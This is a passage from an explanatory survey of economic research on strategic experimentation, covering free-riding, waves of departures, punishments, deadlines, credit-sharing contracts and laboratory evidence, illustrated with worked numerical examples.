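| 2 | 1.16 | 0.16 | 86% | 1.5 |

Waves become rarer over time, but later ones are more likely to end in collapse. If the drug is bad, these two changes cancel out, and a collapse occurs at the constant rate λ. The rate must be λ because an unsuccessful company's belief stays at 1/3 until it learns the truth from its own first success or from a collapse. For the belief to stay constant, a collapse under a bad drug must be as likely at each moment as a first success under a good one.

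### Why chance still matters in a large group

Chance matters even in a large group, although a thousand companies together have enough results to be almost certain about the drug. If each unsuccessful company left with a fixed probability, however small, the number of departures would reveal the truth about the drug, and every company would prefer to wait and count them. The probability of leaving therefore has to shrink as the group grows, so that only a few companies are likely to leave in any round, and luck determines whether the number is zero, one or four.

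In the example, only about 1.4 companies on average ever abandon a good drug, however large the group. In half of all large groups with a good drug, no company ever leaves. But companies with a bad drug stay too long, for 1.69 units of time on average instead of the 0.69 that each would stay alone.

| | Payoff if the drug is good | Payoff if the drug is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company alone | 0.75 | −0.50 | 0.125 |
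| A company in a large group | 1.00 | −0.75 | 0.125 |
| A company that knows the truth from the start | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 |

Murto and Välimäki prove that the gain and the loss cancel out exactly in groups of any size. Companies learn from each other only when they are willing to leave, and by then they expect nothing from staying.

In the general model, a drug can suit some companies and not others. Suppose the market is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the drug suits 80 per cent of companies in a strong market and 20 per cent in a weak one. Departures again begin after 0.69 units of time. But even a company that knew the market was strong would give up after 2.08 units without a success, so by then every unsuccessful company has left. As that time approaches, the rate of collapses in a weak market rises from 1.7 per unit of time at the start to 2.4 at time 1.5 and 13 at time 2.

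Companies with different costs don't need to randomise. Murto and Välimäki explain that if each company's cost is private, unsuccessful companies leave when their cost is above a threshold that depends on which companies have already left. Departures still come in bunches, but companies with low costs now do better than they would alone.

### When each company sees stronger evidence

In Murto and Välimäki's model, evidence builds up slowly, and no company becomes very pessimistic in a single short period. *Social Learning in One-Arm Bandit Problems* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2004; published in 2007) studies companies whose results can be strong evidence either way. The project is good for all of them or for none, payoffs are private, and leaving is final.

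The paper proves that in every equilibrium, each company follows a cutoff for its private belief, which is based only on its own results. The cutoff depends on the date and on who has left. Companies never randomise, because their results vary continuously and almost never put a belief exactly at the cutoff.

With two companies, the cutoff falls for as long as both stay. The longer a partner has stayed, the better its results have probably been, so a company needs worse results of its own before it gives up. If the partner leaves, the company is always less optimistic than it would be if the partner had stayed. But a late departure can still leave it more optimistic than its own results alone would, since the partner must have had reason to stay until then. If the project is bad, both companies eventually leave, even though each encourages the other by staying.

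Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the model with two companies and a project that lasts three rounds. In each round, a company that takes part gains or loses 1. The probability of a gain is 70 per cent if the project is good and 30 per cent if it is bad, and both companies start with a belief of 0.5 that it is good. In equilibrium, a company that loses in the first round leaves. A company that gains and then loses is back at 0.5 based on its own results. If its partner stayed after the first round, the partner must have gained, so the company raises its belief to 0.7 and continues. If the partner left, the company lowers its belief to 0.3 and leaves too.

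Hidden results make joining less attractive than public ones. A company on its own would take part if its initial belief were at least 0.388. With a partner whose results it can see, 0.370 is enough, but with a partner whose results are hidden, it needs 0.383. (Rosenberg and colleagues give 0.3 for hidden results, but a company that joined at that belief would expect a loss.)

In very large groups, the share of companies that leave in the first round reveals whether the project is good, and in the next round nearly all the remaining companies either leave or stay permanently. Because companies learn so much by waiting one round, only those with terrible results leave in the first. If the average gain from a good project equals the average loss from a bad one, and companies discount each round by 10 per cent, a company leaves in the first round only if it puts the chance that the project is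 good below 9 per cent. Some companies still leave a good project by mistake, and they can't return.

This differs from Murto and Välimäki's random waves because the evidence arrives differently. Here, even in a huge group, a fixed share of companies get results so bad that they leave at once, whatever they might learn by waiting. If evidence arrives slowly, no company loses much by waiting a little longer, so the information comes out in small, random amounts.

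Caplin and Leahy (1994), in *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact*, describe a similar sudden change in an industry where firms have private information about demand. At first, all firms follow their routine, so nobody learns what the others know. Eventually some firms' private news is bad enough for them to change course, and the rest react to what this reveals. The model has so many firms that only the behaviour of a whole group is informative, so anyone who knows the true state of demand can predict the date of the crash.

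### Other reasons why decisions come together

Similar decisions made at the same time can look like blind imitation even when everyone uses their information well. Gul and Lundholm (1995), in *Endogenous Timing and the Clustering of Agents' Decisions*, consider two people who each choose a forecast and when to announce it. Waiting makes both worse off, and in equilibrium the person with the more extreme information announces first.

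For example, suppose a project's value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 100. A knows that the first is 70, and B knows that the second is 40. If they announced their forecasts at the same time, A would say 120 and B would say 90, since each would expect the other's number to be 50. Now suppose the person with the higher number speaks first. By the time A speaks, A can tell from B's silence that B's number is below 70, so A expects it to be 35 and says 105. B works out A's number from this forecast and says 110. The forecasts are now 5 apart instead of 30, and both are closer to the true value, 110.

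*Rational Frenzies and Crashes* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1994) shows how people can rush to buy because goods are scarce. Suppose three buyers each want one of two identical machines, and the value each puts on a machine is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller starts with a high price and lowers it steadily. A buyer who values a machine at 100 will wait until the price has fallen to 33, and one who values it at 80 will wait until 31. If somebody buys at 31, only one machine is left for the other two buyers, so anyone who values it at more than 62 now buys at the same price. They buy because the risk of missing out has risen, not because they have learned anything about what a machine is worth to them. With more goods for sale, such a frenzy can also end in a crash, when it becomes clear that nobody left will pay anything close to the last price.

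Members may also leave in a rush without any private information. *Rushes in Large Timing Games* (Anderson, Smith and Park, 2017) shows that this happens if the best places in the order of departure are in the middle. Nobody wants to be among the first or the last, so a large group leaves at the same moment. In the earlier *Greed, Fear, and Rushes* (Park and Smith, 2009), the project's value first rises and then declines, and the rush comes late if members mainly hope to outlast each other.

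### When staying misleads a partner

If leaving reveals failure, a company can hide its failure by staying. This is easiest to see in Renault and colleagues' turn-taking game, where a company that has stopped testing can always start again.

In this example, a test costs 1, and each test of a good drug has a 20 per cent chance of a success worth 10. A success delayed by one period is worth 10 per cent less. Companies A and B both start with a belief of 0.3 that the drug is good. A runs the first test and it fails, which lowers A's belief to 0.255. A second test would bring A an expected immediate loss of 0.49 and later benefits worth 0.46, so if results were public, both companies would stop.

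Now suppose that only A sees the result and B expects A to stop after a failure. If A tests again after a failure, B wrongly concludes that the first test succeeded and runs a test too. A can then learn from B's next move whether B's test succeeded. This raises A's later benefits to 0.79, so A's second test is worthwhile. In equilibrium, B would anticipate this, so the two cannot simply agree to stop after one failure.

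Renault and colleagues calculate the lowest belief at which a test is worth running to get the partner to run another. Here it is 0.196, well below the 0.263 at which a company alone would stop and closer to the planner's 0.176. This is why hidden results can lead to too much testing. The companies do eventually stop if the drug is bad. If both kept testing forever whatever happened, neither would learn anything from the other's actions, and each would stop after enough failures of its own.

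A company can also mislead a partner when all test results are public, if it had private information at the start. In *Strategic Experimentation with Asymmetric Information* (Dong, 2016), two companies play the oil-drilling game, but one of them has seen a private survey of the site. That company drills full time if the survey was good, and may do the same for a while if it was bad, to make its partner think it was good. It may give up at any moment, and if it does, its partner learns that the survey was bad and both stop.

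The longer the informed company keeps drilling, the more likely it seems that the survey was good. This encouragement can outweigh the bad news from the lack of a strike, so the partner may drill more as time passes. With public information alone, total drilling in this game never rises without a strike. Dong also finds that if the survey is accurate enough, the two companies do better on average when only one of them sees it. The uninformed company holds back at first, but after a good survey this does its partner little harm, because the partner is already almost sure that the site is rich. After a bad survey, both benefit from the extra drilling.

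### How to tell the two causes of a wave apart

An outsider who sees several companies leave together should first ask what each knew at the start and what they knew about each other's results. If they started with the same information and shared every test result, a departure could not reveal anything new, which suggests that the others left because they lost the leaver's contributions. Dong's model shows that sharing results is not enough if the companies started with different information, because a departure may then reveal something the leaver knew from the beginning.

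Costs also help show why departures come in waves. If the reason is that each departure removes a contribution, as in the model by Cetemen and colleagues, the member with the highest running cost leaves first and identical members leave together, whatever the team has found. If the reason is that each departure reveals information, a company with high costs may outlast one with lower costs because it has had a success, and identical companies may leave one at a time in one wave and all together in the next.

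If a company with high running costs stays while partners with lower costs leave, that is evidence for the information explanation. But an outsider who sees the company with the highest costs leave first cannot tell which model applies, because unsuccessful companies also leave in order of cost in Murto and Välimäki's version with different costs.

The clearest evidence comes from what the others lose when a partner leaves. The three companies with costs of 9, 6 and 2 share one search and all its results. Suppose A has to withdraw at a gap of 0.4 because its owner has gone bankrupt for unrelated reasons. Nobody learns anything about the search from this, but continuing now costs B too much, and C leaves once B has gone. If A's creditors kept paying for its share of the work, B and C would stay. In a group with private results and separate costs, the bankruptcy would not make anyone else leave.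 But if A left because of its own results, the others might follow even if someone else took over its work.

How the remaining companies behave after a wave can also help show whether bad news or lost contributions caused it. Companies that relied on the leaver's contribution usually search harder to make up for part of it, whereas bad news alone gives them no reason to. A company that left because it took its partners' departures as bad news may want to return if the remaining ones stay for a long time, since this suggests that they have had successes. Companies that left because of lost contributions have no such reason to return.

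Many real alliances share some costs and keep some results private, so both causes can operate at once. A departure then raises the remaining members' costs and makes them less optimistic, and the two effects together may set off a wave of departures that neither would have caused alone. To separate the effects, an analyst would need some departures with a known outside cause and others in which the leaver's work continued.

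## Ways to reduce free-riding

Free-riding makes most teams search too slowly and stop too early. The remedy depends on what the team's organiser can influence, which may be how members respond to each other's past behaviour, when the project ends, how members divide the reward, who sees which results, or who joins.

### Threatening to stop the search

Most of the equilibria so far have been Markov equilibria, in which companies ignore how they reached their current situation. If companies can react to each other's past behaviour, they can punish a company that does too little.

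Hörner and colleagues study such punishments in bandit games in which companies revise their choices at short, regular intervals. The companies agree to test the new option full time until their shared belief falls to some low level. If one stops sooner, they all stop testing unless their belief is very high. A public lottery decides when they return to the original agreement.

The threat works because each company learns from its partners' tests. If everyone stops testing when one company lapses, each company is in effect deciding for the whole team, so it has the same reasons to continue as the planner does.

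When news is continuous and noisy, as in Bolton and Harris's game, this can bring the companies as close as they like to the planner's outcome. In the earlier example, four companies stop at a belief of 0.251 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium, while the planner stops at 0.146. Suppose they agree to keep testing until the belief falls to 0.15. A company that skips testing for one interval just above that belief saves an amount proportional to the interval's length. But it gives up the chance that good news from its test will lift the belief and keep the whole team testing. The value of that chance is proportional to the square root of the interval's length, because the typical change in the belief is too. If the companies review their choices a hundred times as often, the saving from skipping an interval falls to a hundredth, but the loss falls only to about a tenth. With short enough intervals,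 a company therefore loses more by skipping than it saves.

The punishment also has to remain credible after good news. It does here, because a little good news raises the belief only slightly above 0.15, far below the 0.276 at which a lone company would stop. So if the others stop testing, the company that skipped will stop too.

When news comes in jumps, the chance of a success during an interval is proportional to the interval's length. Shorter intervals therefore reduce the saving from slacking and the expected loss that deters it by the same proportion, and the outcome depends on how far a success raises the companies' belief. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2018) show in *Strongly Symmetric Equilibria in Bandit Games* that the companies can achieve the planner's outcome if a success at the planner's cutoff leaves the belief at or below the lone company's cutoff. If a success lifts the belief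 higher, a company that slacked is willing to continue alone after a partner's success, so the threat to stop deters slacking less effectively.

In the earlier example, where a poor site produces strikes a fifth as often as a rich one, four companies fail the test. The planner would stop at a belief of 0.155, but a strike at that point raises the belief to 0.48, well above the lone company's cutoff of 0.263. At best, the companies drill until the belief falls to 0.237, compared with 0.260 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium. The planner's cutoff is lower for a larger team, so a strike at that cutoff leaves the belief lower. In this example, a team needs 15 companies to pass the test.

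If one strike proves that the site is rich, everyone will drill there forever, whatever happened before, so threats can't extend the search, but they can still speed it up. The table shows four oil companies that start with a belief of 0.5 that the site is rich.

| | Drilling stops at | Each company's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A company alone | 0.333 | 1.125 |
| Symmetric Markov equilibrium | 0.333 | 1.152 |
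| Best equilibrium with punishments | 0.333 | 1.210 |
| Joint plan | 0.167 | 1.267 |

With punishments, the team achieves 60 per cent of the possible gain over working alone, up from 19 per cent without them, but the companies still abandon a rich site as often as before.

These agreements require companies to see each other's effort and react quickly. Punishment also hurts the companies that carry it out, so they will be tempted to forgive, and a company that expects forgiveness has little reason to keep working. One sign of this is a company slacking repeatedly while its partners carry on.

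### Why threats do less on a Brownian path

Cetemen and colleagues argue that history-dependent strategies do not remove the inefficiency in their game, because nobody can punish a member for leaving too early. In the team with fixed scopes and costs of 9, 3 and 0.5, the best plan keeps A searching until the gap reaches 0.973, but A prefers to leave at 0.5. B and C cannot threaten A, because A gains nothing from their later discoveries. They also can't persuade A to stay by promising to search for longer, because A's limit of 0.5 already assumes that they will never leave.

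This does not contradict the result for bandit games, where a company that stops testing still benefits from its partners' discoveries, so it would lose out if they stopped too.

However, the argument about early departures does not apply to low effort. For the earlier pair of identical companies with costs of exp(s²), the best joint plan raises each company's scope from 0.71 to 1 and raises the gap at which both leave from 0.607 to 0.736. The companies could agree to follow this plan and return to the ordinary equilibrium as soon as either slows down.

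At gaps below 0.607, a company that slows down saves a little now but gives up a faster search later. At gaps between 0.607 and 0.736, both companies leave at once when they return to the equilibrium. A company that slows down in this range therefore spends a little more on search and then loses its partner, which is worse than leaving immediately. Neither company wants to leave before 0.736, because at the planned scopes this is also the gap at which each prefers to leave.

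If identical companies can see each other's effort and react quickly, threats can restore the whole plan, contrary to the general claim by Cetemen and colleagues. Their claim does hold when costs differ enough that one member wants to leave before the planned gap. For example, if one company's costs are twice the other's, the plan keeps both searching until the gap reaches 0.510. But at the planned scopes, the company with higher costs would rather leave at 0.458, and no threat can stop it.

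### Setting a deadline when effort is hidden

Companies can't punish slacking they can't see. In *Collaborating*, Bonatti and Hörner (2011) study a team whose members share the benefits of success but can't observe each other's effort. They find that members work too little and put work off, and that projects take longer in larger teams.

Suppose two companies work on a project that has a 50 per cent chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, a company working full time makes the breakthrough at a rate of 1 per unit of time. The breakthrough is worth 1 to each company, full-time work costs 0.25 per unit of time, and the discount rate is 0.1.

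A company that postpones a little work loses some interest on what that work is worth. In return, its partner may succeed in the meantime and make the work unnecessary. In equilibrium, these effects are equal. Let p be the belief that the project is feasible, λ the success rate, α the cost of effort, r the discount rate and U the total effort of a company's partners. Then

r(pλ − α) = α·pλ·U.

At the starting belief of 0.5, this gives U = 0.2, so each company spends only 20 per cent of its time on the project. Effort falls as the belief falls towards 0.25, where the expected benefit no longer covers the cost, but it never reaches zero. In a team of four, U is the combined effort of three partners, so each company works a third as much as it would in a pair. Total effort starts at 0.27, compared with 0.4 for the pair.

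A deadline removes the benefit of waiting. Just before the deadline, a company can no longer postpone work, so it works full time as long as the project is still worthwhile. If the deadline is close enough, both companies work full time from the start. In the example, the longest deadline with this effect is 0.44 units of time, which is also the best deadline.

| Two companies | Chance of completing a feasible project | Payoff of each company |
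|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 67%, but very slowly | 0.194 |
| Best deadline | 58% | 0.197 |
| Joint plan | 86% | 0.247 |

Without the deadline, the pair takes 3.4 units of time to reach the same 58 per cent chance, almost eight times as long as with it. But the deadline hardly improves payoffs, because the companies give up earlier and complete fewer feasible projects.

The deadline also has to be firm. If there is no breakthrough by then, the companies still put the project's chance of being feasible at 29 per cent, so both would like to continue. If they expect an extension, they have no reason to hurry. A project with this problem will have bursts of work before each deadline, followed by another extension.

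Deadlines can create another problem if each member alone knows whether their own part has succeeded. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) finds that unsuccessful partners free-ride when the deadline is far away. When it is close, successful partners hide their success so that the others keep working. A lack of good news late in a project is therefore weak evidence that nobody has succeeded.

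Making effort visible does not reliably reduce free-riding, because partners who see a company shirk may work more later. Bonatti and Hörner likewise conclude that better monitoring does not necessarily help. Weinschenk (2016), in *Procrastination in teams and contract design*, identifies conditions under which deadlines don't benefit a team either. In that setting, a contract is the more powerful remedy, especially if it can treat members differently.

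### Dividing the reward

Wu (2024), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, shows that the right contract can remove free-riding completely when one success settles the question. The contract depends only on who makes the breakthrough. It leaves everyone else exactly as well off as under the status quo and gives the winner the rest.

Suppose four oil companies each earn 1 per unit of time from their old fields. If one of them strikes oil at the new site, each can earn 2 per unit of time there. The first company to strike oil also receives 2 immediately. Normally all four benefit equally from the higher income, so each would like another company to drill. Under Wu's contract, each of the other three pays the finder 1 per unit of time after the strike. They then keep 1 each per unit of time, and the finder earns 5.

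The finder's income rises by 4, as much as the four companies' combined income would rise without the contract. Each company therefore counts the whole team's gain when it decides whether to drill. It also has no reason to wait for a partner's strike, because that would leave it with the same income as its old field provides.

| Division of income after a strike | Finder earns | Each of the others earns | Drilling stops at a belief of |
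|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 2 | 2 | 0.333 |
| Wu's contract | 5 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Winner takes all | 8 | 0 | between 0.100 and 0.111 |

The planner also stops at 0.167. If the winner takes everything, the companies go on drilling when the site is no longer worth the cost, because each is afraid that another will find oil first. (The range in the last row applies to equilibria in which companies never drill more as they become more pessimistic.)

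The contract works even if effort is hidden, and following the plan is then the only equilibrium. It can also make these companies drill below 0.333, which no threat of punishment can do.

It can also make them less willing to help each other. A company that gives a partner a useful hint may help that partner win, and so lose an income of 4 per unit of time. This problem does not arise in Wu's model, because all companies see all results and cannot make each other's work more productive. In a real laboratory, this reluctance could undo much of the benefit. One sign would be that members work hard but stop discussing unfinished ideas.

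Wu offers another version for teams that can't or would rather not identify who made the breakthrough. It divides part of the reward equally and the rest according to each member's share of the effort at the moment of success. In the oil example, the companies would divide half of the later income equally, and the other half and the immediate payment of 2 by effort. If all four are working full time, they receive equal amounts.

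This version gives members less reason to hide ideas, because they all gain from a success, whoever achieves it. But someone has to measure effort at the moment of success, and members may pretend to work hard when they sense a breakthrough is near.

Both contracts can accommodate members with different amounts of time or equipment by guaranteeing each member the value of their own status quo. They don't work when some members are better searchers than others. The planner would then want members to stop searching at different beliefs, but Wu notes that the bonus can be right only for the most productive member.

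These contracts also depend on a single breakthrough that ends the uncertainty. On a Brownian path, no result ends it, so the main need is to pay a member such as A for staying, whether or not it makes the next discovery.

### Controlling who sees the results

Some organisers can't pay members but can decide what members learn. In *Optimal Feedback Dynamics Against Free-Riding in Collective Experimentation*, Chen, Eraslan and colleagues (2024) consider an authority that collects people's experiences with a new product, such as a vaccine. They find that full transparency is not the best policy, because people would rather wait and see what happens to others. As long as the authority has seen no bad news, it should recommend the product, but only with some probability.

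A simplified example with two dates shows why limiting what an authority publishes can help. Suppose a vaccine is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one is worth 10 to each person and a bad one is worth −6, so taking it now is worth 2 on average. Waiting a year reduces the benefit by 10 per cent. If early users' experiences reveal the truth and the authority publishes them, people who wait can take the vaccine only if it is good, so waiting is worth 4.5 on average. Everyone then waits, so there are no experiences to publish.

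Now suppose the authority promises to recommend a good vaccine only 40 per cent of the time, never to recommend a bad one, and otherwise to say nothing. A person who waits and hears nothing will put the chance that the vaccine is good at 37.5 per cent, and at that chance taking it is worth nothing on average. Waiting is then worth only 1.8, so people take the vaccine now.

The policy works by making information less useful to people who wait, including those with good reasons to wait. It fails if early users can tell others about their experiences directly. The authority must also keep its promise a year later, when telling everyone the truth would be kinder. If people expect it to break that promise, they will wait, and few will take the vaccine at first.

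In a team whose members hold their own results, the members can enforce cooperation by excluding anyone who doesn't contribute. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, design a procedure for this called CAOS. Suppose several hospitals compare treatments over a fixed number of rounds and have a shared plan for who should try which treatment. In each round, they take the following steps:

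1. Each hospital compares what it can expect from staying in the group with what it can expect alone. If staying is no better, it leaves for good.
2. Those that stay use the treatments in the plan and show each other which ones they used.
3. Only hospitals that followed the plan exchange results.
4. They pass on everything they have received, so that all of them have the same information for the next round.

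The order matters because, if hospitals exchanged results before showing which treatments they had used, one could use the treatment that already looks best, collect the others' results and leave.

Barnea and colleagues prove that no hospital can gain by departing from the procedure while the others follow it. They also bound each hospital's regret, the expected shortfall from not always using the best treatment. If the plan gives all hospitals the same treatment in each round, each hospital's regret is no greater than if everyone had followed the plan. With standard learning methods, the main part of this regret shrinks as the group grows. However, the guarantee compares CAOS with the chosen plan, so a poor plan will still give poor results.

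Excluding one hospital in CAOS does less harm to the others, who can continue without it, than the punishment in Hörner and colleagues' game does to the rest of the team. In that game everyone sees every result, so the team can deny information to one company only by producing none.

The guarantee is weaker if the plan treats members unequally. Suppose a hospital working alone has a regret of 100. Under a plan for 11 hospitals, one chosen at random does most of the risky testing and has a regret of 200, while the others have 20 each. The average is only 36, but the chosen hospital would rather work alone, so it leaves. Another is then chosen and leaves too, and so on until all 11 work alone with a regret of 100 each. The remedy is to spread the risky work more evenly.

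CAOS also requires proof of which treatment each hospital used and the outcome, so members can withhold results but cannot forge them. Without this proof, a hospital could invent results and stay in the group, and the others might notice only when its results failed to match their own.

### Choosing overconfident members

A member who expects too much from the search will stay longer, which may offset the temptation to leave early. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) studies many entrepreneurs who search separate Brownian paths and care about both their best result and how it ranks against the others'. The paths have no trend, but each entrepreneur believes their own rises on average. More optimistic entrepreneurs tolerate a wider gap between their best result and their current one, so they search for longer and find better results.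 Their results also become more unequal, because the extra persistence adds most to the best ones.

A false belief can improve the result of a search and still leave the searcher worse off. An entrepreneur who doesn't care about rank but wrongly believes that the path has a trend uses the earlier formula for a path with a trend. With a scope of 1 and a cost of 3, believing in a trend of 1 widens the stopping gap from 0.167 to 0.203. The expected result improves by the same 0.036, but the true expected payoff falls from 0.083 to 0.079 because the extra search cost exceeds that improvement.

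Howes and colleagues do not model teams, but the same formula can be used to work out the effect of such a mistake in one. Suppose that only A believes in a trend while the team is intact, in the team with fixed scopes and costs of 9, 3 and 0.5. The table gives the true payoffs.

| A's imagined trend per unit of time | A leaves at | A's payoff | Total payoff of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
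| 4.5 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 1.46 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.60 |
| 8.4 | 1.45 | −0.65 | 1.43 |

The best joint plan gives a total of 1.63, so a large mistake by A can recover most of what is lost when A leaves early. But the mistake makes A worse off, and B and C have no reason to correct it. If A's optimism keeps the team together until the gap reaches 1.5, the total returns to about its starting value.

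The same optimism in C would be much less useful, because C is the last to leave, and once it is alone, any extra search costs C money and helps nobody else. Optimism is also harmful in a team of identical members with fixed scopes, because they already leave when the planner would want them to.

*Procrastination in Teams* describes another bias that can help. People who give too much weight to the present, and don't realise they will do so again, are known to put work off. Under some assumptions about how they revise their beliefs when they notice this, having such teammates can eliminate inefficient free-riding.

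Choosing members for their mistaken beliefs is hard to do well, because the right person has to be wrong by the right amount. The mistake may also disappear as the search goes on. A member who keeps seeing flat results should eventually doubt that the path is rising, and may then leave as early as they would have without the mistake.

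## How the predictions compare with experiments and field data

Laboratory experiments support the prediction that people test less when they can learn from a partner's results. The evidence on when partners stop and how they share the work is weaker. None of the studies below tests whether one member's departure makes others leave.

### Free-riding on a partner's results

Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, gave 52 students 20 rounds of a short bandit game. Each round had two periods. In each period, a player either took a fixed sum or drew three balls from an urn with an unknown mix of colours, earning $5 for every red ball. Both partners saw any draws before they chose again.

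Players with a fixed sum of $8 are the most informative. Three draws bring $7.50 on average if every mix is equally likely, so their only reason to draw is to learn about the urn. An $8 player should wait and watch if the partner has a fixed sum of $4, because that partner would draw anyway, but should draw if the partner has a fixed sum of $12 and so would not draw.

In the first period, $8 players drew 22 per cent of the time with a $4 partner and 47 per cent with a $12 partner, compared with predictions of 0 and 100 per cent. The difference is good evidence of free-riding, because only the partner had changed. But more than half the time, $8 players did not draw even with a $12 partner, who was unlikely to draw. They made this mistake more often than the mistake of drawing alongside a $4 partner, although it cost them about twice as much on average ($0.75 compared with $0.36).

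Boyce and colleagues conclude that people undervalue information. Players also did not know how likely each mix was, and Hoelzemann and Klein (2021) suggest in *Bandits in the lab* that a dislike of this uncertainty may have led them to test too little. The published version of Boyce and colleagues' experiment, *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab*, also reports a bias towards too little testing and a significant strategic effect.

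Hoelzemann and Klein ran a longer experiment with 100 participants at a university in Sydney, using the oil-drilling game of Keller and colleagues. The safe option gave 10 points per second. The risky one had a 50 per cent chance of being good, in which case it gave 2,500 points about once every 100 seconds; otherwise it gave nothing. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average.

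Participants played in groups of two or three and could always see each other's choices and results. In half the groups, the risky option was either good for everyone or bad for everyone. In the other half, its quality was independent for each player, so partners' results were no help in judging it. Comparing the two kinds of group shows how people respond to information they can use.

A lone player should test until the belief falls to 0.233. In a pair that follows Markov strategies, at least one partner should already be free-riding at beliefs between 0.233 and 0.343, and both should test at beliefs above 0.358. For groups of three, 0.361 replaces 0.343 and 0.374 replaces 0.358.

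| Share of time spent on the risky option | Pairs, same quality | Pairs, independent quality | Threes, same quality | Threes, independent quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs at which someone should free-ride | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Higher beliefs, at which everyone should test | 68% | 90% | 63% | 93% |

Players tested much less when they could learn from partners, but they also cut back at beliefs where, in theory, they had no reason to. In pairs, but not in groups of three, the reduction was significantly larger in the range of beliefs where the theory predicts free-riding. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that players may have tried to free-ride within this range but misjudged where it was. A dislike of testing while others watch could produce the same pattern.

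Players did understand that their partners' results were useful. When the quality was the same for everyone, they earned 20 per cent more in pairs and 45 per cent more in threes. Eye trackers also showed that players in pairs looked at their partner's results about three times as often, as a share of all glances at results.

### Taking turns

Players in this game have to swap roles if they follow Markov strategies. In the best equilibrium with punishments, however, they all test until they reach the point where a lone player would stop.

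The participants' behaviour looked more like taking turns. Before the first success, exactly one partner was testing 63 per cent of the time in pairs with the same quality, compared with 20 per cent in pairs with independent quality. Players in same-quality pairs also switched options more often (3.1 times per game, compared with 0.8), and fewer of them followed a cutoff (29 per cent, compared with 83 per cent).

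Some of this could have happened by chance. Partners in pairs with the same quality each tested 59 per cent of the time on average. If they had done so independently, exactly one would have been testing about 48 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 63 per cent, which suggests some coordination, although it could also mean that one partner did most of the testing in some pairs.

The participants had little financial reason to prefer one equilibrium to another. Hoelzemann and Klein calculate that each player's expected payoff is 1,699 points in the best equilibrium and about 1,690 in the Markov equilibria. The difference was worth about 10 Australian cents. Taking turns may have seemed natural or fair, and companies with more at stake might behave differently.

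### When players give up

The predicted cutoffs fit the data poorly. In pairs with independent quality, players tested 82 per cent of the time overall, exactly as the theory predicts for the games they played, but this average combines two opposite mistakes. Players tested too little at beliefs above the lone player's cutoff, and in groups of both sizes they still tested 66 to 76 per cent of the time below it, when they should have stopped.

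The evidence below the cutoff is thin because only two of the six games lasted long enough to provide a comparison. Hoelzemann and Klein also calculated players' beliefs from the results instead of asking the players. Players who lowered their beliefs too slowly would have kept testing for too long.

Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, did ask people for their beliefs in a related game and found this kind of slow adjustment. When participants could see each other's effort and had no success in the first stage, they put the chance that their project was good at 29 per cent on average, while Bayes' rule implied 21 per cent.

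Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement effect, as the theory predicts when successes are conclusive. Below the cutoff, each player tested less when partners' results were useful. By contrast, Brütt reports that Kwon (2020) found that groups tested at more pessimistic beliefs than predicted and produced more information than individuals.

These findings may be compatible, because each player can free-ride while the group still learns more than an individual would. In Hoelzemann and Klein's pairs with the same quality, each partner tested 51 per cent of the time below the cutoff, so together they tested more than one player with independent quality.

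Testing the encouragement effect that Bolton and Harris described would require a game in which one success does not settle the question. Hoelzemann and Klein recommended such a test in 2021.

von Essen, Huysentruyt and Miettinen (2019), in *Exploration in Teams and the Encouragement Effect*, tested another kind of encouragement with 436 participants. Two players took turns to decide whether to pay to open one of four chests. One chest held a treasure, and both players received its full value if either found it. If the first player opened an empty chest, the second player's chance of finding the treasure rose from one in four to one in three. With a treasure of 700 points, this raised the expected value of opening a chest from 175 to 233 points, while the cost was 200.

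People might also open a chest to return a partner's effort. To separate this motive from the effect of information, von Essen and colleagues used a second game with the same average rewards but no uncertainty. They found strong support for an effect of information beyond reciprocity. This effect applies to teams that know a solution exists, so that each failure narrows the search. In the bandit games and on a Brownian path, failures make further search less attractive.

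### Whether visible effort helps

Brütt's experiment tests the prediction that partners who share a reward will work less at first if they can see each other's effort. In the experiment, 384 students worked in pairs for 30 rounds, changing partners each round. Each project had a 50 per cent chance of being good. If it was, the chance of a breakthrough in each of two stages equalled the partners' average effort. A breakthrough paid each partner €13, while full effort cost €2 per stage.

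In theory, people hold back when their effort is visible to avoid discouraging their partner in the second stage. The last row of the table gives the expected payoff, after effort costs, if both partners choose the efforts shown.

| | Hidden effort, equilibrium | Hidden effort, observed average | Visible effort, equilibrium | Visible effort, observed average | Best joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
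| Effort in the first stage | 34% | 61% | 10% | 71% | 100% |
| Effort in the second stage | 65% | 34% | 77% | 27% | 0% |
| Each partner's expected payoff | €4.07 | €3.92 | €4.01 | €4.02 | €4.50 |

Participants worked harder in the first stage when effort was visible, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.058). They expected hard work without success to make their partner more pessimistic, but they did not reduce their effort because of it. Brütt attributes this to people leading by example and creating a norm of working hard.

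Short-sightedness may also explain part of the high effort. Someone who cared only about their own payoff in the first stage would choose 81 per cent. But they would choose the same effort whether or not their partner could see it, so short-sightedness cannot explain the difference between the two treatments.

Brütt concludes that teams largely overcame free-riding. The payoffs were less encouraging because participants put in too little effort in the second stage. When effort was visible, their reported beliefs would justify 47 per cent effort even for someone who ignored their partner's payoff, but they chose 27 per cent. Visible effort may therefore help a team start faster without making it much better off.

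### Stopping when nearby results are alike

The path models assume that searchers understand that neighbouring options have similar values. Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov tested this with 2,497 people online. Each participant completed 25 searches along a row of 100 hidden prizes worth up to $1. Uncovering a prize cost 5 cents, and participants kept the best prize they found in each search, minus these costs. Some were told that neighbouring prizes differed by at most 10 cents, and others were told that they differed by at most 5.

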